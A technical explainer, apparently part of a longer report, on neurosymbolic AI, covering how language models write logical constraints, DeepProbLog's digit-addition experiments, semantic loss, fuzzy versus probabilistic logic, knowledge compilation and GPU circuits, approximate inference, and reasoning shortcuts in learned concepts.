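The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.79, and 7.8% of its formulas contained syntax errors. Google's gemma4-31b came second with 0.71 and 3.9%, while its predecessor gemma3-27b scored only 0.04, with syntax errors in more than half its formulas. Scores also varied widely by type of problem, with gpt-oss-120b reaching 0.96 on logic puzzles but only 0.32 on a set of harder constraint problems.

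Asking for the rules with more detailed descriptions also raised the average F1 across models from 0.33 to 0.46. Models scored 0.58 when they wrote their constraints in CPMpy, a Python library by Tias Guns of Leuven, and 0.36 when they used the bare numerical format that solvers read.

Recall was generally higher than precision, so the formulas tended to allow cases they should have ruled out. Such formulas can still have a high F1 score. One of the paper's examples is the formula "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward", which allows seven of the eight combinations of its three variables. A useless formula that allowed all eight would still have a precision of 7/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.93.

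The same illustration shows how easily a formula can differ from what someone meant. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the formula as stating that the car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. But it only forbids standing still in that situation, so a car that drives through a red light satisfies it. Even if a language model translated the sentence perfectly into this formula, the result would not be a safety rule.

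In a second experiment, the researchers generated formulas using the most successful format and a detailed prompt, built them into neural networks, and compared the results with networks that used the correct formulas. gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were exactly equivalent to the correct one. Two smaller models produced no usable formula for six and seven tasks, respectively. Networks with usable generated formulas were usually almost as accurate as those with the correct ones, with average losses in F1 below 0.03.

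One formula allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have, but accuracy hardly dropped, probably because the network learned from its training examples to avoid the invalid ones. Another formula, written by the small model qwen3-8b, allowed only 2% of the valid combinations and lowered F1 by 0.11. A formula that is too strict therefore seems to hurt accuracy more than one that is too loose. But a loose formula can be worse when outputs must be guaranteed valid, because the network could still produce the wrongly allowed ones on new data.

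These results cover only open-weight models and formulas about a fixed list of variables, which are simpler than rules such as the one for grandparents. Stronger models may well make fewer mistakes. An engineer can test any rule, wherever it came from, on positive and negative examples, as an ILP system does, and reject it if it fails. This catches many errors with little effort, but it would not have caught the rule that made Ann everybody's grandparent, because that rule fitted all four examples. Someone still has to read the rule or think of an example that exposes the mistake.

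## Connecting a neural network to a logic program

Logical rules work on facts, but a camera produces pixels, so the traffic program needs a way to turn an image into a probability for `red(light1)`. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network for this. It adds one construct to ProbLog, the neural predicate, which is a statement whose probability comes from a network instead of the programmer. The rest of ProbLog is unchanged, including the sum over possible worlds.

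The usual illustration is adding handwritten digits. The images come from MNIST, a widely used collection of small greyscale pictures of single digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits. The individual images have no labels, so the network has to learn to read digits from the sums alone.

### From two images to a probability

The program has two lines:

```
nn(m_digit, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
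addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, D1), digit(B, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

The first line declares the neural predicate `digit`. Given an image, the network `m_digit` outputs a probability for each value of D from 0 to 9. Its last step, called a softmax, turns ten raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so ProbLog can treat them as a choice between ten alternatives. The second line is an ordinary rule that defines addition.

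Suppose the label of a training example is 12. The query is then `addition(image1, image2, 12)`. The computer first grounds the program, which means that it replaces the variables with actual images and digits and keeps only what could help to prove the query. Seven pairs of digits add up to 12, from 3 and 9 to 9 and 3, so seven versions of the rule remain. Next, the network processes both images. Say it gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being an 8, and the second image 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 9. Only two of the seven pairs now have a probability above zero:

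P(sum is 12) = P(3 and 9) + P(8 and 4) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

Adding up the probabilities of the proofs gave the wrong answer for the burglar alarm, because a burglary and an earthquake can happen together. It works here because the first image can't be both a 3 and an 8. DeepProbLog compiles the query into a circuit anyway, so it also gets the right answer for programs whose proofs overlap.

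### How the error reaches the network

The label is correct, so the probability of 12 should be close to 1. The loss is its negative logarithm, −ln(0.46), or about 0.78. To reduce it, the computer needs the gradient for every weight w in the network. The chain rule of calculus splits this into parts, where L is the loss, P the probability of the query and pᵢ the probability the network gives to digit i:

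∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂P × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂w)

The last factor comes from backpropagation, the standard method of passing gradients back through the layers of a network. The circuit supplies ∂P/∂pᵢ. It does so by carrying a gradient along with each probability and applying the usual rules for differentiating sums and products at each step. For the first image, the results are:

- ∂P/∂p₃ = 0.4, because a 3 gives 12 only if the other digit is a 9.
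- ∂P/∂p₈ = 0.6, because an 8 needs a 4.
- ∂L/∂P = −1/0.46 = −2.17, so ∂L/∂p₃ = −0.87 and ∂L/∂p₈ = −1.30.

Raising either probability would lower the loss, but the two have to add up to 1. Raising the probability of the 8 lowers the loss more, so training moves some probability from the 3 to the 8.

*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) gives a more intuitive way to get the same gradient. It proves that this gradient equals the one for training the network towards the probabilities the digits have once the label is known. Given that the sum is 12, the first image is a 3 with probability 0.28/0.46, or 0.61, and an 8 with probability 0.39. Training therefore lowers the probability of the 3 from 0.70 towards 0.61, and the same calculation shows that it raises the probability of the 9 in the second image from 0.40 towards 0.61. A gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the scores that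 go into the softmax would move the 3 to 0.66 and the 9 to 0.50, raising the probability of the label from 0.46 to 0.50.

If the images show a 3 and a 9, this step improves the network's reading of the second image but worsens its reading of the first, because the sum alone doesn't determine which digits produced it. Other examples can correct the error, such as a 3 next to a very clear 1 with the label 4. The same weights process every image, so what the network learns from those examples also applies to this pair.

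### The first experiments

The 2018 paper and its extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared the system with a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. This network had to classify the images directly into one of the possible sums, with no rule for addition. The extended version reports these accuracies on new images:

| Task | Training examples | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
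|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

DeepProbLog's advantage grows as the amount of training data shrinks, although with 300 examples its accuracy varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was 25 percentage points). The comparison deliberately favors DeepProbLog, which was given the definition of addition that the baseline had to learn. Manhaeve and colleagues also tried a better baseline, which processed each image separately with the same layers. It learned faster than the first baseline but was still slower to learn and less accurate than DeepProbLog.

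After a small change to the program, a network trained only on one-digit sums also reached 93.4% on two-digit numbers without further training. This was possible because its outputs stand for digits, which any program about digits can use. The convolutional network's outputs stand for sums from 0 to 18, so they cannot represent larger sums.

Another experiment replaced some of the labels with random numbers. With 80% of the labels replaced, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 8.8% and DeepProbLog's to 46.4%. A version of DeepProbLog with an extra rule, which stated that a label might be random with some unknown probability, reached 73.2% and estimated that probability at 0.803. A person reading the program can tell what this number refers to, which is rarely true of a learned weight.

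In the experiments on program induction, a programmer wrote most of a program and left a hole for a network to fill. One program added numbers column by column, and the network had to learn which digit to write and which to carry. Another sorted a list by comparing neighbours, and the network had to learn when to swap them. The experiments compared DeepProbLog with differentiable Forth, which fills holes in programs in the language Forth. Both systems learned addition perfectly. After training on lists of four numbers, differentiable Forth sorted 49% of lists of eight correctly, while DeepProbLog sorted all of them and all lists of 64. On word problems in arithmetic the two were about equal, at 96% and up to 96.5%.

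Calling this "program induction" overstates it, because the hole in the program is filled by a neural network rather than a rule that people can read. But the program's structure makes the network easy to check. The addition network receives two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so it has only 200 possible inputs. If its most likely output is correct for all of them, the program will add numbers of any length correctly.

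The remaining experiments combined neural learning with learning the probabilities in the program. In the 2018 paper, DeepProbLog was trained on a game with a coin and two urns. After 256 examples, it recognised the coins and colours, had learned how often each occurred, and correctly predicted the outcome of all 64 test games. A simplified poker game in the extended version was harder. The system had to recognise four visible cards and learn the distribution of a fifth, which it usually couldn't see. In six of ten runs, it recognised every card and estimated, for example, that the hidden card was a queen with probability 0.396 (the true value was 0.4). In the other four, it confused queens with aces or treated queens and kings as the same card.

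Something similar happened when two networks were trained to tell heads from tails and the only labels were "same" or "different". Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one, and 33 found a logically equivalent one that, for instance, swapped heads and tails. With 20 examples in which one coin was also labelled, 96% of runs found the intended solution.

### Logic in the architecture or in the loss

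DeepProbLog puts the logic in the architecture: the network supplies facts, and rules compute the answer from them. The alternative is to let the network predict everything, including the answer, and to use logic only during training, as a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a penalty of this kind:

semantic loss = −ln P(the formula is true, given the network's outputs)

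Suppose an image classifier should respect the rule "if it is a dog, it is an animal". The network outputs 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "animal". The rule is broken only if "dog" is true and "animal" is false. If we treat the two outputs as independent, this has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the rule holds with probability 0.68. The semantic loss is −ln(0.68), or 0.39. If the network raised "animal" to 0.9, the loss would drop to 0.08. Training adds the semantic loss to the ordinary loss. This takes only a few lines of code in the software that Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepLog*.

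Because the formula is no longer used after training, the model runs as fast as any other network of its size, but it can still call something a dog and not an animal. As Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) explain in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, building logic into the architecture guarantees that the answer follows from the network's predictions by the rule, but requires reasoning about every new input.

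It seems better to put a rule in the loss function if it usually holds but has exceptions, or if it relates several predictions without defining any of them. Building a rule into the architecture works well when the rule fully determines the answer, as addition does.

### Probabilities or fuzzy truth values

A network's output of 0.5 can mean that a statement is either true or false, with even chances. In fuzzy logic, it means that the statement is half true. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) uses the example "happiness requires coffee or a publication". Suppose a researcher is certainly happy, and coffee and a publication each have the value 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic, a common fuzzy logic, "or" adds the values and caps the sum at 1, so the sentence is completely true. If the values are independent probabilities, the sentence is true with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 =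 0.75.

Another fuzzy logic, the product logic, computes "x or y" as x + y − xy and also gives 0.75. But it uses the same formula when the two conditions are identical, so "coffee or coffee" also gets 0.75, although its probability is 0.5. In a large program, different proofs often share facts, and the product logic always combines the proofs as if they were independent.

Fuzzy logic takes little computation because it applies its operations to a formula as written, while exact probabilities usually require compiling the formula first, which can take very long. But fuzzy scores are harder to interpret, and some fuzzy operations can have a zero gradient, which gives the network no signal to learn from. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, "x and y" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. An untrained digit network gives each digit about 0.1, so every pair of digits scores 0. Small changes to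 the weights leave the score at 0, so the gradient is zero and training can't begin.

### Proofs or possible worlds

Neurosymbolic systems also differ in whether they start from a query and look for proofs, or start from a formula and consider all the worlds that make it true. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one of several dimensions for comparing these systems.

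Searching for proofs can save a lot of work. Derkinderen and colleagues count 1,900 versions of the addition rule when it is written out for all digits and sums, but only five are relevant to the query whether the digits in two images add up to 4. The search also yields a chain of steps that a program can show to a user. It usually requires assuming that whatever has no proof is false. This is reasonable for sums but less so for medical records, where a missing diagnosis may just mean that nobody tested for it.

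A Sudoku has no natural starting point for a proof, because its rules only forbid repeated digits. It is easier to treat the rules as constraints and ask which complete grids satisfy them. DeepProbLog combines the two approaches by using proofs to find the relevant part of the program and then defining the query's probability over possible worlds.

### What the variants have in common

De Smet and De Raedt argue that nearly all these systems compute the same kind of quantity. Their definition of neurosymbolic inference is an integral over interpretations ω, each of which assigns a value to every symbol in a formula φ:

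F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω) dω

The logic function l gives the truth value of the formula in that interpretation. The belief function b, which usually comes from a neural network, gives the interpretation a weight. When there are finitely many interpretations, the integral is just a sum, and for the query about 12 it has four terms that matter:

| First digit, second digit | Logic: is the sum 12? | Belief | Product |
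|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0 |
| 3, 9 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 8, 4 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 8, 9 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.46, as before. Semantic loss uses the same sum with a constraint in place of the query. In a typical fuzzy system, the network assigns all belief to a single interpretation, in which "dog" might be 0.8 true, and the integral reduces to the formula's fuzzy value for that interpretation. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into this scheme.

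The definition covers how a system draws conclusions but not how it learns. It also doesn't directly cover the search for the single most likely interpretation, which needs a maximum where the formula has a sum. The definition sets few limits on what counts as logic. Some of the 26 systems use a neural network to compute the logic function too, so a model can meet the definition without containing a rule that anyone could read. De Smet and De Raedt concede that this raises the question of when a system is really symbolic.

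### Newer results on the same tasks

Because their software can switch between designs while keeping everything else fixed, Derkinderen and colleagues could compare them more fairly than earlier papers had. These are the median accuracies over ten runs for adding two numbers of the given length:

| Design | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, probabilistic | 97.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 91.8% |
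| Architecture, fuzzy (product) | 97.9% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Architecture, fuzzy (Łukasiewicz) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss, probabilistic | 97.3% | 83.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Neural network alone | 97.5% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

For single digits, the network alone now performs nearly as well as the network with logic, so the original version of the task no longer distinguishes the designs. With longer numbers, the network's accuracy collapses, and adding a semantic loss barely helps because the network still has to learn addition by itself. The designs were also tested on telling valid from invalid 4×4 Sudoku grids made of digit images. Probabilistic logic in the architecture had an average precision of 99.7%, while the other two designs scored 52.7%, hardly better than guessing. Derkinderen and colleagues don't regard the comparison as definitive. They didn't tune the weight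 of the semantic loss, so the results may understate what it can do.

The product logic did as well as probabilities here partly because the proofs of a sum never overlap. But the product logic failed to learn in two of ten runs on four-digit and on ten-digit numbers when the program added column by column. The probabilistic version reached 85% on ten-digit numbers.

Most of the remaining errors come from reading the digits. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), whose network learned to read about 97% of digits correctly from sums alone, gives a simple ceiling on accuracy. A network that reads 99% of digits correctly reads all the digits of two N-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.99 to the power 2N, which is 92% for four-digit numbers and 82% for ten-digit ones.

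This limits how useful a guarantee is on larger problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that forces a network's outputs to satisfy given constraints, and applies it to arithmetic with up to 1,024 digits. At 99% accuracy per digit, the chance of reading 1,024 images without a mistake is about 1 in 30,000, so the stated sum will usually be wrong even though it always matches the digits the model outputs.

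The purely neural baselines in these comparisons are also weak by current standards. Those in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), for instance, consist of a small digit-reading network with a few extra layers on top. A current general-purpose model can read handwritten digits and add them without any training on sums, since it learned both skills elsewhere. The collapse at four digits therefore applies to small networks that learn from sums alone, not to neural networks in general.

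A foundation model could also replace the trained part of a neurosymbolic system. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) tested this by prompting models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of training a network, on tasks that included sums of five digits and handwritten formulas. If prompting works well, learning to read digits from few examples is no longer much of a reason to use DeepProbLog, and the case for using it depends more on what people can inspect or guarantee. Digit addition provides little evidence of that. It has only ten concepts and simple images, so *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) introduced harder tasks with playing cards.

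### What a trained model reveals

Anyone with access to a trained DeepProbLog model can read its rules, any probabilities it learned for them, and the probability the network gives to each concept for a particular input. For the two images above, the model can also list the two proofs that the digits add up to 12. The more likely proof is 3 + 9, which accounts for 61% of their combined probability, and the other is 8 + 4.

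These facts can mislead when read separately. Without a label, the same model would predict 12, which is more likely than 7 (probability 0.42) or 17 (0.12). But the most likely digit is a 3 in the first image and a 4 in the second, so a display of only the top reading for each image would show "3, 4, sum 12", which looks like an arithmetic mistake. The model is adding correctly over several uncertain readings, and an accurate explanation has to include them.

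A person can also change a concept and see how the answer changes. If someone confirms that the first image is a 3, the probability of 7 rises to 0.6 and that of 12 falls to 0.4, so the model's answer becomes 7. A network that maps images directly to sums has no way to take in this information.

As with the traffic light, the proof stops at the network's output, so it can't explain why the first image got a 0.7 probability of being a 3. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the logic and the network each treat the other "as a black box", which makes it easy to swap in a different network. The proof also can't show whether 0.7 is a realistic estimate. To check that, a reader would have to compare the network's probabilities with how often it is right.

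The proof also does not establish that the output labelled "3" stands for threes. This is a minor worry for single-digit addition, because according to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) the task is provably free of reasoning shortcuts, in which wrong meanings still give the right answers. The coin example allowed such shortcuts. Finding out which pen strokes made the network favour a 3 would require a post-hoc method, such as erasing part of the image and running the network again, and that works just as well on a digit reader with no logic attached.

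## Making the reasoning fast enough to use

In the example of the two images, DeepProbLog had to add only two products because the network had already ruled out most digits. An untrained network hasn't ruled out any, so if two four-digit numbers add up to 9,999, DeepProbLog has to add 10,000 products of eight probabilities each, one for every possible pair of numbers (counting those with leading zeros). Each extra digit per number multiplies the ways of reading the images by 100.

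### Counting weighted worlds

ProbLog's sum over possible worlds is a case of weighted model counting (WMC), in which each world's weight is its probability. If every fact has probability 1/2, all worlds have the same weight, and the result is the number of solutions divided by the number of worlds. WMC is therefore at least as hard as counting solutions, which makes it #P-hard.

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a formula with three variables: "(a or b) and (not b or c)". The probabilities of a, b and c are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Four of the eight worlds satisfy the formula:

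| a | b | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

The weights add up to 0.475.

### From a formula to a circuit

Multiplying the probabilities of the formula's two halves would save work but give the wrong answer, because both halves depend on b. If b is true, the first half holds but the second becomes less likely. "a or b" has probability 0.55 and "not b or c" has probability 0.925, so their product is 0.509, which is too high.

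Knowledge compilation rewrites the formula so that such shortcuts become valid. Here it is enough to split on b. If b is true, all that remains of the formula is c, and if b is false, all that remains is a:

(b and c) or (not b and a)

The two sides of each "and" now share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The two sides of the "or" can never both be true, so their probabilities can be added. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475.

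The result is a circuit with four inputs, two multiplications and one addition. The computer evaluates it by working upwards from the inputs and visiting each connection once, so a circuit twice as large takes about twice as long. A second pass in the opposite direction gives the gradients. When training changes the network's outputs, only the numbers at the inputs change, so the computer can compile the circuit once and reuse it for thousands of training steps.

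The hard step is now the compilation, which is itself #P-hard. Each split leaves two smaller formulas that may need splitting again, so in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every variable. Compilers merge identical pieces, which helps a lot with regular formulas, but nobody knows a method that keeps the circuit small for every formula. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits for digit addition with 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three.

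Speed depends heavily on how the programmer writes the rules. If the program adds column by column, only a carry of 0 or 1 connects one column to the next, and the circuit stays small. Derkinderen and colleagues found that this version took 6.1 milliseconds for a batch of ten-digit additions, hardly more than the 5.2 milliseconds for one-digit additions. They warn that a problem can't always be simplified this way.

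### Circuits on a GPU

Neural networks run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of identical operations at once. Logic circuits are poorly suited to GPUs because their connections are sparse and irregular, so most neurosymbolic software evaluated the circuits' nodes one by one. KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that each node depends only on the layer directly below. Where a connection would skip a layer, it adds dummy nodes. The GPU can then calculate a whole layer at a time.

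In one of KLay's tests, a model had to find a quick route across a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft, using a circuit of 1.1 million nodes. Evaluating the circuit and its gradients for 128 examples took 11.5 seconds node by node on a CPU and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay on a GPU. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so the logic was no longer the slower part. KLay gives exact results, but it still requires a compiled circuit.

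DeepLog, the Leuven software that can switch between neurosymbolic designs, uses KLay for its circuits. Manhaeve and colleagues give these average times in seconds for one addition query, including the neural network but not the compilation:

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0061 | 0.000011 | 0.00000056 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.000041 | 0.0000015 |
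| 3 | 0.13 | 0.0024 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | no entry | 0.20 | 0.054 |

With three digits, DeepLog on a GPU is almost 900 times faster than DeepProbLog, but its running time still grows steeply with the number of digits. Going from two digits to three multiplies the time by 100, and going from three to four multiplies it by about 355. At that rate, a 900-fold speed-up allows roughly one more digit in the same time, and five digits would take about 19 seconds per query.

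A GPU doesn't guarantee a speed-up either. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes a logic engine built for GPUs, but its exact inference is slower than ProbLog's. Reusing compiled circuits did make its training on digit addition 2.74 times faster.

### Why approximate learning is hard too

Training needs gradients, and gradient descent usually works with rough ones, so approximation might seem an easy way out. The Leuven hardness results show that it isn't one in general. The derivative of a formula's probability with respect to the probability of one variable x is a difference between two weighted counts:

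∂WMC(formula)/∂p(x) = WMC(formula with x true) − WMC(formula with x false)

For b in the example, this is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Conversely, adding a dummy variable lets us write any weighted count as a derivative, so exact gradients are as hard to compute as exact probabilities. Maene and colleagues also prove that approximating a derivative so that its relative error probably stays below a chosen limit is NP-hard.

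The obvious approximation is to draw random worlds and record how often the formula is true. The number of draws needed grows as the formula's probability shrinks. For an untrained digit network and the sum 9,999, about one draw in 10,000 succeeds. For a formula with 50 variables and a single solution, one in a million billion would succeed.

Sampling gets easier as the network becomes more confident. On four-digit addition, sampled gradients matched the true ones well after about 700 training steps. But the network had reached that point using exact gradients, so this doesn't show that sampling alone would have worked. The paper proves that, for large formulas, sampling may in the worst case need a network that already predicts all but a few variables correctly. Labelling some concepts by hand may therefore not be enough.

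WeightME, the paper's own method, samples only from worlds in which the formula is true. Under mild assumptions, the number of samples it needs doesn't grow with the formula. It finds these worlds with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula. This search is NP-hard but often feasible. On 120 formulas from a 2021 solver competition, the similarity between its gradients and the true ones averaged 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Product fuzzy logic scored 0.64, and ordinary sampling with 10,000 draws scored 0.04.

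The most discouraging result was that none of the fast approximations could reliably train the variables' probabilities to satisfy a set of 33 easier formulas. Each formula had fewer than 1,000 variables, and exact solvers could handle them easily. Competition formulas may be harder than typical neurosymbolic ones, according to the paper, but the result is a good reason to try an exact solver first.

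### Approximations with and without error bounds

Many systems keep only the most likely proofs. In the two-image example, keeping one proof of the sum 12 would give a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.46. A user would know that the true probability is at least 0.28, but not how much higher it is. A-NeSI, developed by Emile van Krieken and colleagues, instead trains a second neural network to predict the result of the reasoning. This is very fast, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error.

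*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids compilation and still gives bounds. Its algorithm, developed in Grenoble, fixes one variable at a time and runs a checking program, called an oracle, on each partial assignment. The oracle returns "certainly true", "certainly false" or "undecided", and the search continues only when the result is "undecided". For example, if the target sum ends in 7, final digits of 3 and 5 rule out every combination of the remaining digits.

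If the search stops early, the total weight of the undecided cases limits the error. In the three-variable formula, suppose the algorithm has examined only the worlds where b is false. The worlds where a is true satisfy the formula and have a total weight of 0.45. Those where a is false violate it and also have a total weight of 0.45. The remaining 0.10 is undecided, so the probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The midpoint, 0.50, is off by at most 0.05 (the true value is 0.475).

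On four-digit addition, the exact version of DPNL took 6.1 seconds of reasoning per training example and reached 83.2% accuracy. A version with a time limit took 0.27 seconds and reached 82.7%. DeepLog took 0.054 seconds, but that figure excludes compilation and was measured on different hardware. With eight digits, only the time-limited version of DPNL finished. Its accuracy averaged 72.3%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs. A-NeSI reached 70.2% and was over 50 times faster.

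A bound can also be correct but too wide to learn from. In telling valid from invalid 4×4 Sudokus, a time limit of 0.06 seconds per example gave 53% accuracy, close to guessing, and 0.08 seconds gave 88%. Users therefore have to find a workable time limit for each task by trial and error.

NeSySCALE, the European fellowship in Leuven, plans to get its promised error guarantees in a similar way. According to CORDIS, it will use a "dynamic depth-first search", which follows one series of choices to its end before trying another.

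### Languages that avoid the hard cases

Another option is to restrict what a programmer can write. DeepStochLog, by Winters, Marra and colleagues (2021), replaces possible worlds with a grammar. At each step of a derivation, the program chooses one of several rules whose probabilities add up to 1. A derivation's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules chosen. To get the probability of an answer, the program adds up the probabilities of its derivations, without correcting for overlaps. It also stores intermediate results for reuse. A four-digit addition took 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 for one digit, while DeepProbLog timed out at four digits.

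But the probabilities are harder to interpret because some derivations fail. Suppose a grammar picks a noun and a verb independently, each singular or plural with probability 0.5, and rejects mismatches. "Dogs bark" has probability 0.25 in this grammar, although half of all valid sentences have a plural noun and verb. Correcting this requires calculating the total probability of all valid sentences, which takes a lot of computation. Winters and colleagues skip this step because usually only the ranking of the answers matters. But a doctor who needs the actual risk of sepsis can't use the uncorrected probability directly.

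*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses automata to reason about events over time. An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them according to logical conditions. The paper's example is the rule that if a driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. Suppose the network's outputs for the first image imply a probability of 0.86 that the driver is tired or the road is blocked, and its outputs for the second image give a probability of 0.3 that the car is going fast. The probability that the car has broken the rule is then 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, and the probability that it has obeyed the rule is 0.742.

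The program only has to store the probability of each state, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. For sequences of 30 images and the most complex of three rules, one training update took 0.08 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds in DeepStochLog. However, the rule has to fit into a fixed number of states, and someone has to write the automaton, which Manginas and colleagues admit is cumbersome.

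They also tested the method on surveillance videos of people meeting or walking together. It reached an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with ten times as many weights. However, the test used only three videos, and the automaton itself had generated the correct labels, so its rules were guaranteed to match them.

### How large the problems are

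The 9×9 Sudoku has the largest search space of the tasks on which Valentin and colleagues tested DPNL in 2026. The system had to decide whether 81 digit images form a valid grid, and there are 10^81 ways to read them. Exact reasoning timed out. The time-limited version, with a digit reader trained in advance, was right 75.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Regular problems can be much longer, such as the surveillance videos, which had up to 1,054 frames, or the arithmetic with up to 1,024 digits that Konathala's group reported in 2026. The number of images alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

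The neural networks are far smaller than language models. The one in the video experiment has about 259,000 weights, while gpt-oss-120b, one of the open-weight models that wrote logical constraints, has more than 400,000 times as many. The size of a circuit depends on the formula, not on the network that supplies the probabilities, so this gap matters less than it seems.

The number of possible outputs is a more serious obstacle. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically chooses each one from a vocabulary of around 100,000 or more, so a passage of 100 tokens has at least 10^500 possible versions. The probability of each token also depends on the ones before it, whereas most of the methods above treat the network's outputs as independent. A more realistic use is to have a language model extract a few dozen facts from a text, such as who is whose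 sister, and have a logic program use them to work out the other family relations.

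## Checking that learned concepts mean what their names say

The DeepProbLog models that swapped heads and tails gave the right answer every time, even though they misidentified every coin. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the network attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts but the rules still turn them into correct answers in training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), an overview of the problem by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, explains that switching to another neurosymbolic design doesn't prevent it.

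### Three ways to read five digits

Suppose a network has to learn the digits 0 to 4 from sums alone, and the training data contain only four combinations: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. The network must read a 0 as 0, because no other digit added to itself gives 0, and it must then read a 1 as 1. Three readings of the remaining digits fit perfectly:

| Images of 2, 3 and 4 read as | Sum for 2 and 3 | Sum for 2 and 4 | Sum for a new pair, 3 and 4 |
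|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 2+3 = 5 | 2+4 = 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 3+2 = 5 | 3+3 = 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 4+1 = 5 | 4+2 = 6 | 3 |

Two of the three misread every digit above 1. All three have the same loss, so training does not favor the correct one, and each would get a perfect score on a test with new images of the same four combinations.

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes, and changing any one of them changes this example:

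- **The knowledge.** Different pairs of digits have the same sum. If the rule wrote the digits side by side, so that 2 and 3 gave 23, only the intended reading would fit.
- **The training data.** Adding 2+2=4 would fix the reading of 2, and with it those of 3 and 4.
- **The loss.** It depends only on the sums. Both wrong readings give two different digits the same name (2 and 4 both become 3, or 1 and 3 both become 1), and the loss doesn't penalise this.
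- **The network class.** A network that reads each image separately has to read a 2 the same way every time. One that processes both images together could read the 2 differently depending on its neighbour, and 24 readings would then fit instead of three.

With weaker labels, the network can end up learning nothing. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the task with three images and no given sum, in which the first two digits must add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies this rule. Similarly, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* points out that a network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never predicting P.

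### A false explanation and an empty proof

The standard example of the harm is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, trained on data that record only whether it should have stopped. A network that outputs "red light" for both gets every decision right. When a child steps onto the road, the car stops. The proof of that decision accurately shows how the system reached it, but includes the false premise that the light is red, even though there may be no traffic light in sight.

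An engineer could also prove that this car never keeps driving when the concept `pedestrian` is true. The proof would be valid, but `pedestrian` is an output of the network, and this network doesn't switch it on when a person is in front of the car.

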